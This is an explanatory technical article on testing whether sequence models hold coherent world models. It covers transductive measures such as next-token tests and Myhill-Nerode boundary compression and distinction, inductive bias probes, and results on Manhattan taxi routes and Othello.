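# Testing whether a generative model holds a coherent world model: transductive and inductive tests and their weaknesses

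## What is a world model in a sequence model, and how do the two kinds of test differ?

A generative sequence model is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. In the language models behind chatbots, the tokens are words or pieces of words, but people also train sequence models on the moves of board games, the turns of taxi rides and the positions of planets. During training, the network is run on many sequences and adjusted to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next, which is called next-token prediction. To generate a new sequence, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

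The sequences a network trains on usually come from something with its own structure, such as a street plan or the rules of a game. The network may predict them well even though it never receives that structure. Researchers ask whether it has a "world model", meaning that its predictions all fit one structure, such as a single street plan, rather than being inconsistent with each other but right most of the time. They have two kinds of test for this. A transductive test checks whether a fixed model's predictions, on its training domain and task, are consistent with a single underlying structure. An inductive test gives the model a small amount of data on a new task in the same domain and examines how it extrapolates.

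### A walker on a line

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses one of the simplest domains in which a model can be tested for a world model. A walker moves along a line with a fixed number of positions, five in the largest version. It starts at position 1 and emits one token per step: R for a step right, L for a step left, or "stay". In the five-position version, L is illegal at position 1 and R is illegal at position 5. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa compares the walker to a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out each jump to a listener who cannot see the pads. The training data contain 10 million tokens in sequences of 100, in which the walker chooses at random among its legal moves.

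The sequence so far is the prefix, and whatever may follow it is a continuation. The state is the set of facts that determine what can happen next, which on the line is just the walker's position. Every legal prefix leads to exactly one state. The prefixes "R, R, L" and "stay, R" both leave the walker at position 2, so the same continuations are legal after both. For these tests, a world model is a set of states together with a rule that assigns each sequence to one of them. On the line, the rule is to start at 1, add one for every R and subtract one for every L.

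The line is also a finite automaton, which is a system with finitely many states where each token in a given state either leads to exactly one state or is illegal. Its five positions and thirteen legal moves describe it completely. The board game Othello and the streets of Manhattan are finite automata too, with far more states.

One way to predict what the walker can do next is to use a table that lists prefixes from the training data, each with the tokens that followed it. Another is to use the rule that tracks the position. The table works for short prefixes, since there are only 14,411 legal sequences of ten tokens. But there are more than 10^43 legal sequences of a hundred tokens, and the training set holds about 100,000 of them, so the table lacks an entry for nearly every long prefix that comes up in use. The rule works for all of them with its thirteen moves. A trained network may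 use neither method. It could track the position accurately near the left end and make errors further along, or it could treat positions 2, 3 and 4 as the same because all three tokens are legal at each.

### Competing definitions

"World model" has no universally accepted definition, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). The term is most precise in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act with the help of a learned simulator. There it usually refers to a component that predicts how the environment will change, coupled with another that predicts reward, so that the agent can plan by simulating actions. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026) keeps the core of this definition, in which a world model takes a state and an action and produces the next state. Other definitions require a world model to explain as well as predict. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reserves the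 term for causal abstractions that capture the simple mechanisms behind what happens, and adds that people often define it vaguely.

In reinforcement learning there is little mystery about where the world model sits, because engineers put it there. A network that has only ever predicted tokens is a different matter, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, wrote their criteria for that case. They look inside. Cut the network at some intermediate layer, so that a first half $f_1$ turns the input into a vector of internal activations and a second half turns the activations into the output. Let $w$ be the situation in the world, $\alpha$ the process that records it as input, and $\varphi$ a simple function that picks out the part of the situation worth modelling. The network contains a world model if there is also a simple read-out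 function $g$, typically a linear one, such that

$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w).$$

In the line example, $w$ is the walk, $\alpha$ maps it to its tokens, $\varphi$ gives the current position, and $g$ would be a linear function that computes the position from the activations. Both $\varphi$ and $g$ have to be simple because otherwise almost any network would qualify as having a world model.

Even so, the bare definition lets in trivial cases, and Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude them:

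- The world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read the same information straight off the raw input.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function could read it off the output, so that the task itself did not force the network to represent it.
- It is *causal* if it fixes some aspect of what the network outputs. If an experimenter changed the activations from "position 5" to "position 4", the model should start to allow R.
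- It is *local* if it explains the network's behaviour only for some part of the world, which Li and colleagues suspect is the most one can hope for in general-purpose systems.

On the line, a linear read-out of the position from the activations would not count as learned, however accurate it was. In a legal walk, the position is one plus the number of Rs minus the number of Ls, which is already a linear function of the input when each token has its own coordinate. The read-out would count as emergent, because with random walks the correct probabilities are one third for each token at positions 2, 3 and 4, so nobody could recover the position from them.

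The rival approach defines a world model by the network's outputs and ignores its internals. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, assume that the true system is a finite automaton. A generative model *recovers* the automaton if, after any legal prefix, the continuations it can produce with positive probability are exactly those that are legal from the state the prefix leads to. They prove that this is equivalent to exact next-token prediction, in which the model gives positive probability to all the legal next tokens, and no others, after every legal prefix. A continuation is a sequence of next tokens, so a model that is right about every next token is also right about every continuation. Conversely, a wrong next token is itself a wrong continuation of length one. The equivalence holds only for exact prediction, and a model that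 is very nearly right about single tokens can still be far from recovery. In practice, neural networks give every token at least a tiny probability, so a tester has to choose a threshold and count a token as allowed only if its probability is above it.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) defines a weaker behavioural standard, soundness, for a model combined with a method of choosing tokens. The pair is sound if it never chooses an illegal token after a legal prefix (except where no legal token remains). This definition also covers worlds more complex than finite automata. But on the line, a model that always chooses "stay" is sound, because "stay" is legal everywhere, even though the model holds no information about the position. The same model would score 100% on the next-token test, a common measure of the share of a model's top predictions that are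 legal. It would fail to recover the automaton, because it never allows R.

Li and colleagues reject the behavioural approach. They point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, and that it seems unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game. A complete table does qualify under the recovery definition, but Li and colleagues seem right about ordinary usage. The behavioural definition is easier to apply, though, because a tester needs only the model's probabilities and a description of the true system, and doesn't have to guess which layer to examine or how simple a read-out must be. A complete table is also hard to obtain outside very small games, as the numbers for the line show.

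Both kinds of test adopt the behavioural view. They assume a set of states and a rule that maps sequences to states, and they check whether the model's outputs are consistent with that rule. Neither kind involves planning, rewards or locating anything in the activations.

### Transduction and induction

The terms "transductive" and "inductive" come from learning theory. Vladimir Vapnik introduced transduction to machine learning in the 1990s as inference from particular cases to other particular cases, whereas induction goes from particular cases to a general rule. In his lecture slides *Transduction*, Mohri distinguishes the two by what the learner receives. An inductive learner receives a labelled sample and must be able to predict labels for all points, most of which it has not seen. A transductive learner also receives the points that need labels, and has to label only those. Vapnik thought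 transduction was often preferable because someone who needs a few specific answers should not first solve the harder problem of finding a general function.

A transductive test of a world model compares the model's predictions for particular prefixes with its predictions for other prefixes and with the true system. An inductive test gives the model a few cases of a new task, from which it has to learn a function that also covers inputs outside the sample. These terms match Vapnik's usage only loosely, since he was classifying ways of learning and a transductive test involves no learning.

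The division between the two kinds of test is established. In their 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues contrast earlier work on the outputs of a "fixed model" with their own question of whether a "learning algorithm" has a world model embodied in it. *AI World Models (Keyon Vafa)*, a set of notes on one of Vafa's talks, describes the same division as testing on a single task versus testing across many tasks. The labels "transductive test" and "inductive test" are not established, and related papers use similar words for other things. *Tycho* (2026), which describes a system for the interactive puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, uses "transduction-like" for a way of solving a task in which a system goes directly from what it observes to an action without first writing down a reusable rule. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) uses "world model induction" for the process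 of inferring and revising a model through interaction.

### The same walker under both tests

A transductive test of a model trained on the five-position line could compare the prefixes "R" and "R, R", which put the walker at positions 2 and 3. All three tokens are legal after either prefix, so the next token alone cannot distinguish them. The continuation "R, R, R" can, because it is legal from position 2 but runs off the end of the line from position 3. A model whose predictions fit the line must allow this continuation after the first prefix and forbid it after the second. It must also allow the same continuations after "R, R, L" and "stay, R", since both end at position 2. The metrics that Vafa and colleagues proposed in 2024 score how well a model meets these two requirements.

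An inductive test needs a new task. Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model, the usual term for a large model that people adapt to many purposes, as something that takes a dataset and returns a prediction function. People can adapt the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further, usually on a small dataset. With a large language model, they can also put the examples in the prompt. A world model then restricts the prediction function, whose output may depend on the input only through the state. If the states are the five positions and the new task is to label each sequence 0 or 1, only 32 of the $2^{14,411}$ ways to label the legal ten-token sequences meet this restriction. A tester might pick the one that gives 1 to positions 2 and 5 and 0 to the rest, fine-tune the model on a handful of prefixes with these labels, and check how it labels other prefixes. Many functions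 fit so few examples, so the model's other labels depend on its inductive bias, the kinds of function it tends to learn when the data allow many. The inductive bias probe of Vafa and colleagues repeats this procedure over many small random datasets. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) uses a related design for agents, which first interact with a grid world and then face separate test tasks about it.

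The two tests can disagree. A lookup table covering all prefixes of up to ten tokens would pass every transductive test within that range. But "R, R, L" and "stay, R" occupy separate rows even though they lead to the same position, and a learner that only attached new labels to rows would have no basis for applying one row's label to the other. It would fail the inductive test, while a learner that tracked the position would pass. The inductive test therefore captures some of what Li and colleagues found missing from behavioural definitions, without examining the network's internals.

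Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets well enough to predict their positions, and Isaac Newton later derived those orbits from general laws of motion and gravity. Vafa (2025) remarked in a thread on the paper that Newton did not add much for someone who cares only about orbits, but that the same laws also explain pendulums, cannonballs and rockets. A test of orbit predictions alone would not have distinguished Kepler's account from Newton's. Vafa now thinks that behaviour on new tasks better captures what people want from foundation models, and the 2025 paper applies this idea to a network trained on simulated orbits. However, a failure on a new task is harder to interpret than an illegal move, because fine-tuning changes the network. Bad extrapolation may come from the extra training as well as from what the model had learned before.

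## How do transductive tests check for one underlying structure?

The simplest transductive test is the next-token test. A tester gives the model the start of a sequence and checks whether the token with the highest probability is legal in the true system. The score is the share of these top tokens that are legal.

### The next-token test in chess and Othello

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) ran a test of this kind in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. They trained a network with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch on 200,000 chess games. They wrote each move as the square a piece leaves followed by the square it reaches, with one token per square, so a tester can prompt the network about a single piece. After the moves e2e4, e7e5, g1f3, b8c6, d2d4 and h7h6, White's bishop on f1 can move to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. The tester adds the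 token f1 and reads off the network's top prediction for the next square. Predicting g1 would be wrong because bishops move only diagonally. A move to g2 would be diagonal, but it's illegal because White's own pawn is there.

The test positions came from games outside the training set, each more than 50 moves in. When Toshniwal and colleagues prompted the network with the piece that the player actually moved next, its top prediction was legal 97.7% of the time. For other pieces that could legally move, the figure was 91.9%. They also checked whether the network ranks all of a piece's legal squares above the illegal ones. If a piece had five legal squares, for example, they counted how many of the network's top five predictions were legal. The network scored 85.6% on this stricter measure. The lower score is unsurprising because the network was trained only on real games, in which players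 choose sensible moves and leave many legal ones unplayed.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, moved the test to Othello, where each token is one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. They trained one network on 20 million random games and another on about 110,000 championship games. On held-out games, the top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the network trained on random games, 5.17% for the one trained on championship games, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

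A network could reach such scores by memorising games. To check, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every random game that begins with it from the training data, which cuts out a quarter of the game tree. The error rate rose to only 0.02%. Memorised move sequences can't explain that result, although the training data may have included some of the same boards, reached through other moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) also counts illegal top predictions, and adds a version in which the model generates two moves at a time.

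### From legal tokens to recovery

There is a good theoretical reason to look at single tokens. Vafa and colleagues proved in 2024 that a model recovers the whole automaton if and only if it allows exactly the legal next tokens after every legal prefix. Let $L^W(q)$ be the set of continuations that are legal from state $q$ in the true automaton $W$, and let $L^m(s)$ be the set of continuations that the model $m$ allows after prefix $s$. Recovery means that $L^m(s) = L^W(q)$ whenever $s$ leads to $q$.

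The next-token test is weaker than this condition. It checks only the top token, so a model can pass even if it rules out most legal next tokens. It also reports an average, whereas the equivalence holds only if the model is right after every legal prefix. Small error rates add up over long sequences. If a model errs on 1% of tokens and the errors are independent, it completes a 100-token sequence without a mistake only 37% of the time.

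Exact recovery is also too much to expect from training on examples. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* cites E. M. Gold's 1967 result that learning from samples cannot in general produce a model that allows all the legal sequences and no others, even when the true system is a finite automaton. A tester therefore needs to know how close a model comes, and the next-token score is a poor measure of that.

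### Cumulative Connect-4

Vafa and colleagues' counterexample is a simplified version of Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping disks into seven columns, each of which holds $n$ disks. Any column that isn't full is a legal move, and play continues until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. Each token is a column number from 1 to 7, and the state is the number of disks in each column.

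Consider a model that gives every column a probability of 1/7, whatever the moves so far. It holds no information about the board, but it makes a mistake only when some column is full. Suppose the columns hold 1,000 disks each. A column can then contain any number of disks from 0 to 1,000, which makes $1001^7$ states, and in $1000^7$ of them no column is full. If all states count equally, the share in which every one of the model's predictions is legal is

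$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993.$$

In nearly all the remaining states only one column is full, so six of the seven predictions are still legal. Averaged over all states, a randomly chosen prediction from the model is legal 99.9% of the time. The figures depend somewhat on how the tester picks positions. In games between random players, the columns all fill up at about the same time, near the end, and roughly 96% of positions come before the first column is full. Even so, a model with no information about the board would score very well.

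Choosing tokens at random works less well on the five-position line than in Connect-4. Over a long random walk, the walker spends 4/13 of its time at the two ends, where one of the three tokens is illegal, so the model would make an illegal choice about 10% of the time. In Connect-4, the columns are so tall that the model rarely reaches a state where it could make an illegal move.

They also make different boards very hard to tell apart. For example, the shortest continuation that is legal on an empty board but illegal on a board with a single disk in column 1 is a run of 1,000 disks in column 1. A model that treated the two boards as identical would make no mistake on either of them for the next 999 moves.

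### The Myhill-Nerode theorem

Two prefixes are equivalent if every continuation is either legal after both or illegal after both. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s that a finite automaton can describe a set of legal sequences exactly when the prefixes fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and that the smallest such automaton has one state for each class. So for any two different states of the smallest automaton, at least one continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other.

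The theorem doesn't guarantee that this continuation is short. The next-token test can detect a confusion between two states only if a single token separates them, and no single token separates any two of positions 2, 3 and 4 on the line.

The theorem is about the smallest automaton, which can have fewer states than there are positions. If the ends of the line were joined to make a circle, every token would be legal everywhere, so all five positions would have the same continuations and the smallest automaton would have only one state. A test based only on which continuations the model allows could not show whether the model tracked the position.

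Vafa and colleagues use the theorem to split the continuations of two states into those that separate them and those that don't. The Myhill-Nerode interior of states $q_1$ and $q_2$ contains the continuations that are legal from both:

$$\mathrm{MNI}^W(q_1,q_2) = L^W(q_1) \cap L^W(q_2).$$

The Myhill-Nerode boundary contains the minimal continuations that are legal from $q_1$ and illegal from $q_2$:

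$$\mathrm{MNB}^W(q_1,q_2) = \{a_1 \dots a_k \in L^W(q_1) \setminus L^W(q_2) : a_1 \dots a_j \in \mathrm{MNI}^W(q_1,q_2) \text{ for all } j < k\}.$$

"Minimal" means the continuation ends at the token that separates the two states. Without this condition, each separating continuation would count again with every possible ending attached.

Take $q_1$ as position 3 on the line and $q_2$ as position 2. From position 3, "L, L" takes the walker to position 1, but from position 2 the second L runs off the end. The same happens if the walker pauses on the way, as in "stay, L, L" and "L, stay, L". The continuation "L, L, stay" is also legal from 3 and illegal from 2, but "L, L" has already separated the positions, so the longer version does not belong to the boundary. Among continuations of up to three tokens, the boundary is therefore

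$$\{\text{LL},\ \text{stay-L-L},\ \text{L-stay-L}\}.$$

The boundary depends on the order of the states and on the length limit. Only "R, R, R" is in the boundary from 2 to 3, which consists of continuations of the same length that are legal from 2 and illegal from 3. Raising the limit to four tokens would add five continuations to the boundary from 3 to 2, and removing the limit would make that boundary infinite, because the walker can stay put any number of times.

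The interior is much larger than the boundary even here. Of the 25 legal three-token continuations from position 3, 21 are also legal from position 2. A model that treated the two positions as the same would be right about most continuations of either, so a tester who scored it on a random sample would see few errors.

### Boundary recall and boundary precision

The remedy is to score the model only on continuations that separate states. If a prefix $s_1$ leads to $q_1$ and a prefix $s_2$ leads to $q_2$, the model's boundary between the prefixes is defined in the same way as the true boundary, but with $L^m(s_1)$ and $L^m(s_2)$ in place of the true sets. The model's boundary depends on the prefixes and not just on the states, because a model may treat two prefixes that lead to the same state differently.

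Write $B^W$ for the true boundary and $B^m$ for the model's. Let $D^W$ contain every continuation, minimal or not, that is legal from $q_1$ and illegal from $q_2$, and let $D^m$ contain every continuation that the model allows after $s_1$ and forbids after $s_2$. Boundary recall is the share of the true boundary that the model reproduces:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B^W \cap D^m|}{|B^W|}.$$

Boundary precision is the share of the model's own boundary that really separates the two states:

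$$\text{precision} = \frac{|B^m \cap D^W|}{|B^m|}.$$

On the line, let $s_1$ be "R, R", which leads to position 3, and $s_2$ be "stay, R", which leads to position 2. Suppose that the model wrongly allows "L, stay, L" from position 2 and is otherwise right. It correctly allows "L, L" and "stay, L, L" after $s_1$ and forbids them after $s_2$. But it allows "L, stay, L" after both, so it misses one of the three continuations that separate the prefixes, and its recall is 2/3. The model's boundary consists of the other two continuations, which both correctly separate the positions, so its precision is 1.

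A model that allows everything has a recall of 0, because there is no continuation that it allows after one prefix but forbids after another. For the same reason, the uniform model of cumulative Connect-4 has a recall of 0 for every pair of different boards, however tall the columns. A model that always chooses "stay" also has a recall of 0, because it forbids "L, L" both from position 2, where the sequence is invalid, and from position 3, where it is valid.

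### Why compression and distinction are both needed

Vafa and colleagues apply these formulas to two kinds of pairs. For sequence distinction, they choose two prefixes that lead to different states and report recall and precision. For sequence compression, they choose two prefixes that lead to the same state and so should have exactly the same continuations.

When $s_1$ and $s_2$ lead to the same state, the true boundary is empty, so recall has a zero denominator and only precision is used. If the model allows even one continuation after $s_1$ that it forbids after $s_2$, the pair scores 0, because no continuation is both legal and illegal from the same state. If the model's boundary is also empty, the pair scores 1 by convention. Fractional compression scores are therefore averages over many pairs.

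Four imaginary models of the line show how a model can score well on one test and poorly on another. The compression column compares "R, stay" with "stay, R", which both end at position 2. The other columns compare "R, R" with "stay, R", using continuations of up to three tokens.

| Model | Compression | Distinction recall | Distinction precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the true rule | 1 | 1 | 1 |
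| Wrongly allows "L, stay, L" from position 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Allows everything | 1 | 0 | undefined |
| Forbids R right after the prefix "stay, R" | 0 | 1 | 3/4 |

The model that allows everything compresses perfectly because it treats all prefixes alike. A tester who measured only compression would give a perfect score to a model with no information about the position.

The model in the last row reproduces the whole true boundary, so its recall is 1. But it also uses the token R to separate "R, R" from "stay, R", even though R is legal from both positions, and this false separation lowers its precision to 3/4. It fails the compression test because it allows the walker to step right from position 2 after one route but not after the other. It could still score 100% on the next-token test, because its top token can be legal even when it wrongly forbids another token.

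Trained networks can also do better on one test than the other. In the taxi experiments of Vafa and colleagues, the network trained on random walks through Manhattan distinguished different states almost perfectly but passed the compression test only about half the time.

The order of the two prefixes can change the result. If the tester swapped the prefixes in the compression column, the model in the last row would score 1, because it allows everything after "R, stay" that it allows after "stay, R". Averaging over many pairs makes it likely that such a fault shows up in one order or the other.

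### Running the tests

The line is small enough to check by hand, but for a real network the model's boundary is out of reach, because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with their length. Vafa and colleagues estimate it by sampling. In their taxi data, each sequence starts with an origin and a destination, continues with compass directions and finishes with an end token that is legal only at the destination. The state is therefore the current intersection together with the destination, and 4,580 intersections give about 21 million combinations. The compression test runs as follows:

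1. Draw a state at random, with the same chance for each.
2. Draw a length, and walk backwards from the current intersection for that many random steps. Do this twice to get two different prefixes of the same length that lead to the same state. Use only prefixes whose tokens all have a probability above 0.01 under the model.
3. Let the model generate 30 complete continuations after one prefix, using only tokens with a probability above 0.01.
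4. Feed each continuation to the model after the other prefix, and check whether every token again has a probability above 0.01. A single failure gives the pair a score of 0.
5. Average over the pairs of prefixes for each state, and then over states.

To test distinction, the tester draws two different states and a prefix that leads to each. The tester finds the true boundary by checking all continuations of five tokens on the real map and keeping the minimal ones that are legal from the first state and illegal from the second. Recall is the share of these that the model allows after the first prefix and forbids after the second. To measure precision, the tester again samples 30 continuations from the model after the first prefix and cuts each one off at the first token the model forbids after the second prefix. Precision is the share of these shortened continuations that are also legal from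 the first state and illegal from the second on the real map. Vafa and colleagues average the results over 1,000 pairs of states.

The states are drawn uniformly, whereas the next-token test takes positions as they occur in the test sequences. A rare pair of intersection and destination therefore counts as much as a common one, so a model can't do well just by being right about the states most sequences pass through.

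A limit of five tokens works for street maps, where longer limits barely change the results. It would be too short for tall Connect-4 boards, where separating two states might take 1,000 tokens, so the estimated boundary would often be empty. For Othello, Vafa and colleagues therefore sample complete games from both the model and the true rules. They also use a different method to find prefixes that lead to the same board: they simulate 1,000 random games and look for boards that at least two of them reached.

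### The threshold and the sampling

The 0.01 in these steps is the acceptance threshold, the probability above which a token counts as allowed. On the line, this threshold easily separates legal tokens from illegal ones, because a well-trained model gives each legal token a probability of about one third, or one half at the ends, and illegal tokens almost none.

In other domains, a legal token can be rare in the training data, so a threshold that is too high can make the model appear to forbid legal moves. This may happen after one prefix but not another, which lowers the compression score. If the threshold is too low, the model appears to allow illegal moves, which lowers its recall. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* calls any such threshold ad hoc and instead searches for legal sequences that lead the model to output an illegal move.

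Vafa and colleagues also tried accepting a fixed number of top-ranked tokens. On the line, two tokens are legal at each end and three at the other positions, so accepting the top two forbids a legal move in the middle, and accepting the top three allows an illegal one at the ends. A third rule accepts the most likely tokens until their combined probability passes a chosen level, so the number of accepted tokens can vary by position.

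Because the compression test only samples continuations, it can miss ones that the model treats inconsistently, but any inconsistency it finds is real. If 10% of the model's continuations would expose an inconsistency, 30 samples miss all of them about 4% of the time, and if only 1% would, about 74% of the time. The compression scores are therefore upper bounds on what an exhaustive check would give at the chosen threshold.

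Continuation length makes a bigger difference. The random-walk taxi network that passes the full compression test about half the time passes it every time if the tester looks only one token ahead, so the weakness of the next-token test also appears in a trained network. But a longer continuation also gives the network more chances to make an error. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) argues that failures on the taxi test come from the difficulty of the whole ride, not from an error about where the two prefixes end. A failed pair proves that the model's predictions are inconsistent, but it doesn't locate the token at which they went wrong.

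## What have transductive tests found, and do they penalise faithful learning of the training data?

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues ran their most detailed test on taxi rides. They took the pickup and dropoff points of real rides in early 2014 and matched them to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. The median intersection has two legal exits. The ride records contain no routes, so they constructed routes in three ways:

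- For *shortest paths*, they computed the shortest route for each ride, which gave 2.9 million sequences and 120 million tokens.
- For *noisy shortest paths*, they lengthened the streets at random to imitate traffic, did this 50 times, and computed the shortest routes each time. This gave 31 million sequences and 1.7 billion tokens.
- For *random walks*, they started at a random intersection and took random legal turns. This gave 91 million sequences and 4.7 billion tokens.

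They trained two networks with GPT-2's architecture on each dataset, one with 89.3 million parameters and one with 1.5 billion, and kept whichever predicted held-out rides better. This was the smaller network for shortest paths and the larger one for the other two datasets.

All three networks are good at finding routes. Given an origin and destination that never appeared together in training, they produce a legal route 96% to 99% of the time. For the network trained on shortest paths, 97% of the routes are also the shortest possible. The scores on the structural tests are much lower:

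| Training data | Next-token test | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| None (untrained network) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The next-token test doesn't distinguish between the three trained networks, but the other tests clearly separate the random-walk network from the other two. The next-token scores are rounded, and none of the networks is perfect.

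The random-walk network's advantage doesn't establish that random data teach the map better, because that network also had many more parameters than the shortest-path network and about 40 times as many training tokens. The noisy-path network is the same size as the random-walk network and had 14 times the data of the shortest-path network, yet it scores about as badly as the shortest-path network. So a bigger network with more data isn't enough by itself. But the random-walk network had nearly three times as many tokens as the noisy-path network, so the comparison can't show how much of its advantage comes from randomness and how much from the extra data.

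Vafa and colleagues also found that the shortest-path network's compression score is lower at intersections with more two-way streets. Later results on the same benchmark are somewhat better but still far from perfect. Wizwand's leaderboard page *World Modeling on Manhattan taxi rides* lists four training methods from November 2025 with compression scores between 0.32 and 0.71. All four produce legal routes at least 97% of the time.

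### Reconstructing the map

Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the street map implied by each network's routes, since a compression score doesn't show what that map looks like. They picked 6,400 random pairs of intersections and had each network generate a route for every pair. An algorithm then built a map from the routes, with the intersections fixed at their real locations. The algorithm draws the real streets a route follows, but when the route takes a turn that doesn't exist, it adds a false street, choosing the endpoint that lets the route continue legally for as long as possible.

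In the main version of the algorithm, a false street can span at most half a mile, each intersection can have at most four exits, and no two exits can have the same direction. The algorithm couldn't fit 1,987 of the random-walk network's 6,400 routes within these limits. The resulting map has streets that pass over other streets, and streets labelled northwest that lead east.

A network with a perfect map could produce a messy drawing if it made occasional mistakes. To test this explanation, the researchers took legal routes and changed a turn at random in 20% of them, matching the share of the random-walk network's routes that were illegal. The map drawn from these corrupted routes looked much more like the real Manhattan than the network's did.

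This control rules out isolated slips, but it matches only the share of bad routes, not the number of errors in each. A route with one changed turn usually needs only one false street. A network that had all the streets right but lost track of the car's position could make many wrong turns in a single ride and leave a much messier map. It would still fail to hold a world model, since a world model includes the rule that assigns each sequence to a state, but this failure is different from having the wrong streets. It would also fit Beckmann and colleagues' argument that the taxi networks have difficulty with the length of the ride.

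The random pairs are harder than ordinary test rides, with 65% to 80% of routes legal instead of over 95%. Vafa and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with pairs drawn as in the training data, where over 95% of routes are legal, and still found false streets in the maps.

### Detours

The detour experiment tests whether any of this matters to someone using the network for directions. As the network generates a route, the tester replaces each proposed turn, with a fixed probability, by a legal turn chosen at random. The tester also makes sure that a legal way to the destination remains. The table gives the share of rides that the network completes legally:

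| Training data | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

In a harsher version, the tester substitutes the legal turn to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The results are similar, except that the random-walk network falls to 0.51 at the highest substitution rate.

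In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa describes the 1% condition as closing 1% of the streets, but in the experiment, 1% is the chance of a detour at each turn. A shortest-path sequence contains about 38 turns on average, so about 68% of rides ($0.99^{38}$) would meet no detour. The network completed 69%, so a single detour was apparently enough to make most rides fail.

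### Othello

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When detours replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the random-game network completed 97% of games legally and the championship network completed 5%.

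This shows that an ordinary network can come very close to passing both tests, so the method doesn't inevitably produce scores as low as the taxi ones. It also fits the pattern from Manhattan. Vafa explains in the MIT article that random players make the whole range of possible moves, including bad ones that champions avoid. But there were also well over a hundred times as many random games as championship games.

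### Would a perfect predictor pass?

Vafa's explanation suggests an objection to the tests. A network trained on shortest paths should give almost no probability to a legal but longer route, because the training data contain no such routes. In the distinction test, this low probability counts as classifying the route as illegal. A network could therefore score poorly because it learned its data faithfully, even if it encoded the whole street map.

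Suppose the walker on the line has a destination, always goes straight there, and then emits an end token that is legal only at the destination. If the destination is 5, a perfect predictor of these walks allows only "R, R, end" from position 3 and only "R, R, R, end" from position 2. Among continuations of up to three tokens, the true boundary from 3 to 2 has four members: "L, L", "stay, L, L", "L, stay, L" and "R, R, end". The perfect predictor forbids the first three after every prefix, so its recall is 1/4.

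The same limit applies to any map. If a model allows just one route after each prefix, then

$$\text{recall} \le \frac{1}{|B^W|},$$

where $B^W$ is the true boundary. To see why, suppose that two members of the boundary were both beginnings of the same route. One would then be the beginning of the other, and the longer one would not be minimal. With five continuations in the boundary, the ceiling is 0.20, which happens to be the shortest-path network's average score. Precision suffers as well. If the shortest route goes east after one prefix and south after the other, the perfect predictor forbids east after the second prefix, even where a street runs east.

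So the low distinction scores of the two networks trained on shortest paths are poor evidence about their maps. This objection follows from the definitions, and *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* notes a closely related problem in chess, where next-token training on strong games gives a network no way to tell illegal moves from bad ones. As a remedy, it trains some networks to spread their probability evenly over all legal moves. For networks trained on strong games, this brings the set of moves with a probability of at least 0.01 closer to the true legal set, as the objection predicts.

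Compression does not penalise faithful learning of shortest paths in this way. Any final part of a shortest route is itself a shortest route, because a shorter ending would shorten the whole route. The right continuation after a prefix therefore depends only on the state, which consists of the current intersection and the destination. Two prefixes that reach the same state should have the same continuation, wherever they started. Apart from exact ties between routes, a perfect predictor of shortest paths would score 1 on compression, while the trained network scores 0.10.

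That doesn't quite prove that the network has the streets wrong. It may be uncertain which of two routes is shorter and favour one of them after some prefixes but not others. A legal turn could then have a probability above the threshold after one prefix and below it after another, even if the network's map of the streets is consistent.

The score of 0.05 for the noisy shortest paths is hard to interpret, because the traffic is part of the state and the process behind these data therefore has more states than the street map. There are only 50 versions of the traffic, so the route so far can reveal which version produced it. Two prefixes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination may point to different versions, with different shortest routes from there. A perfect predictor would then allow different continuations after the two prefixes and fail the compression test.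 Only the plain shortest paths therefore support the simple argument.

Random walks avoid the problem because they include every legal turn, and a perfect predictor needs only the current intersection, the destination and the number of turns so far. The number of turns matters because walks have a maximum length, but it doesn't affect the compression test, which compares prefixes of equal length. A perfect predictor of random walks would therefore pass the test, but the trained network failed it for half the states. This is the best evidence in the taxi study that a network can predict legal turns almost perfectly without holding a consistent map.

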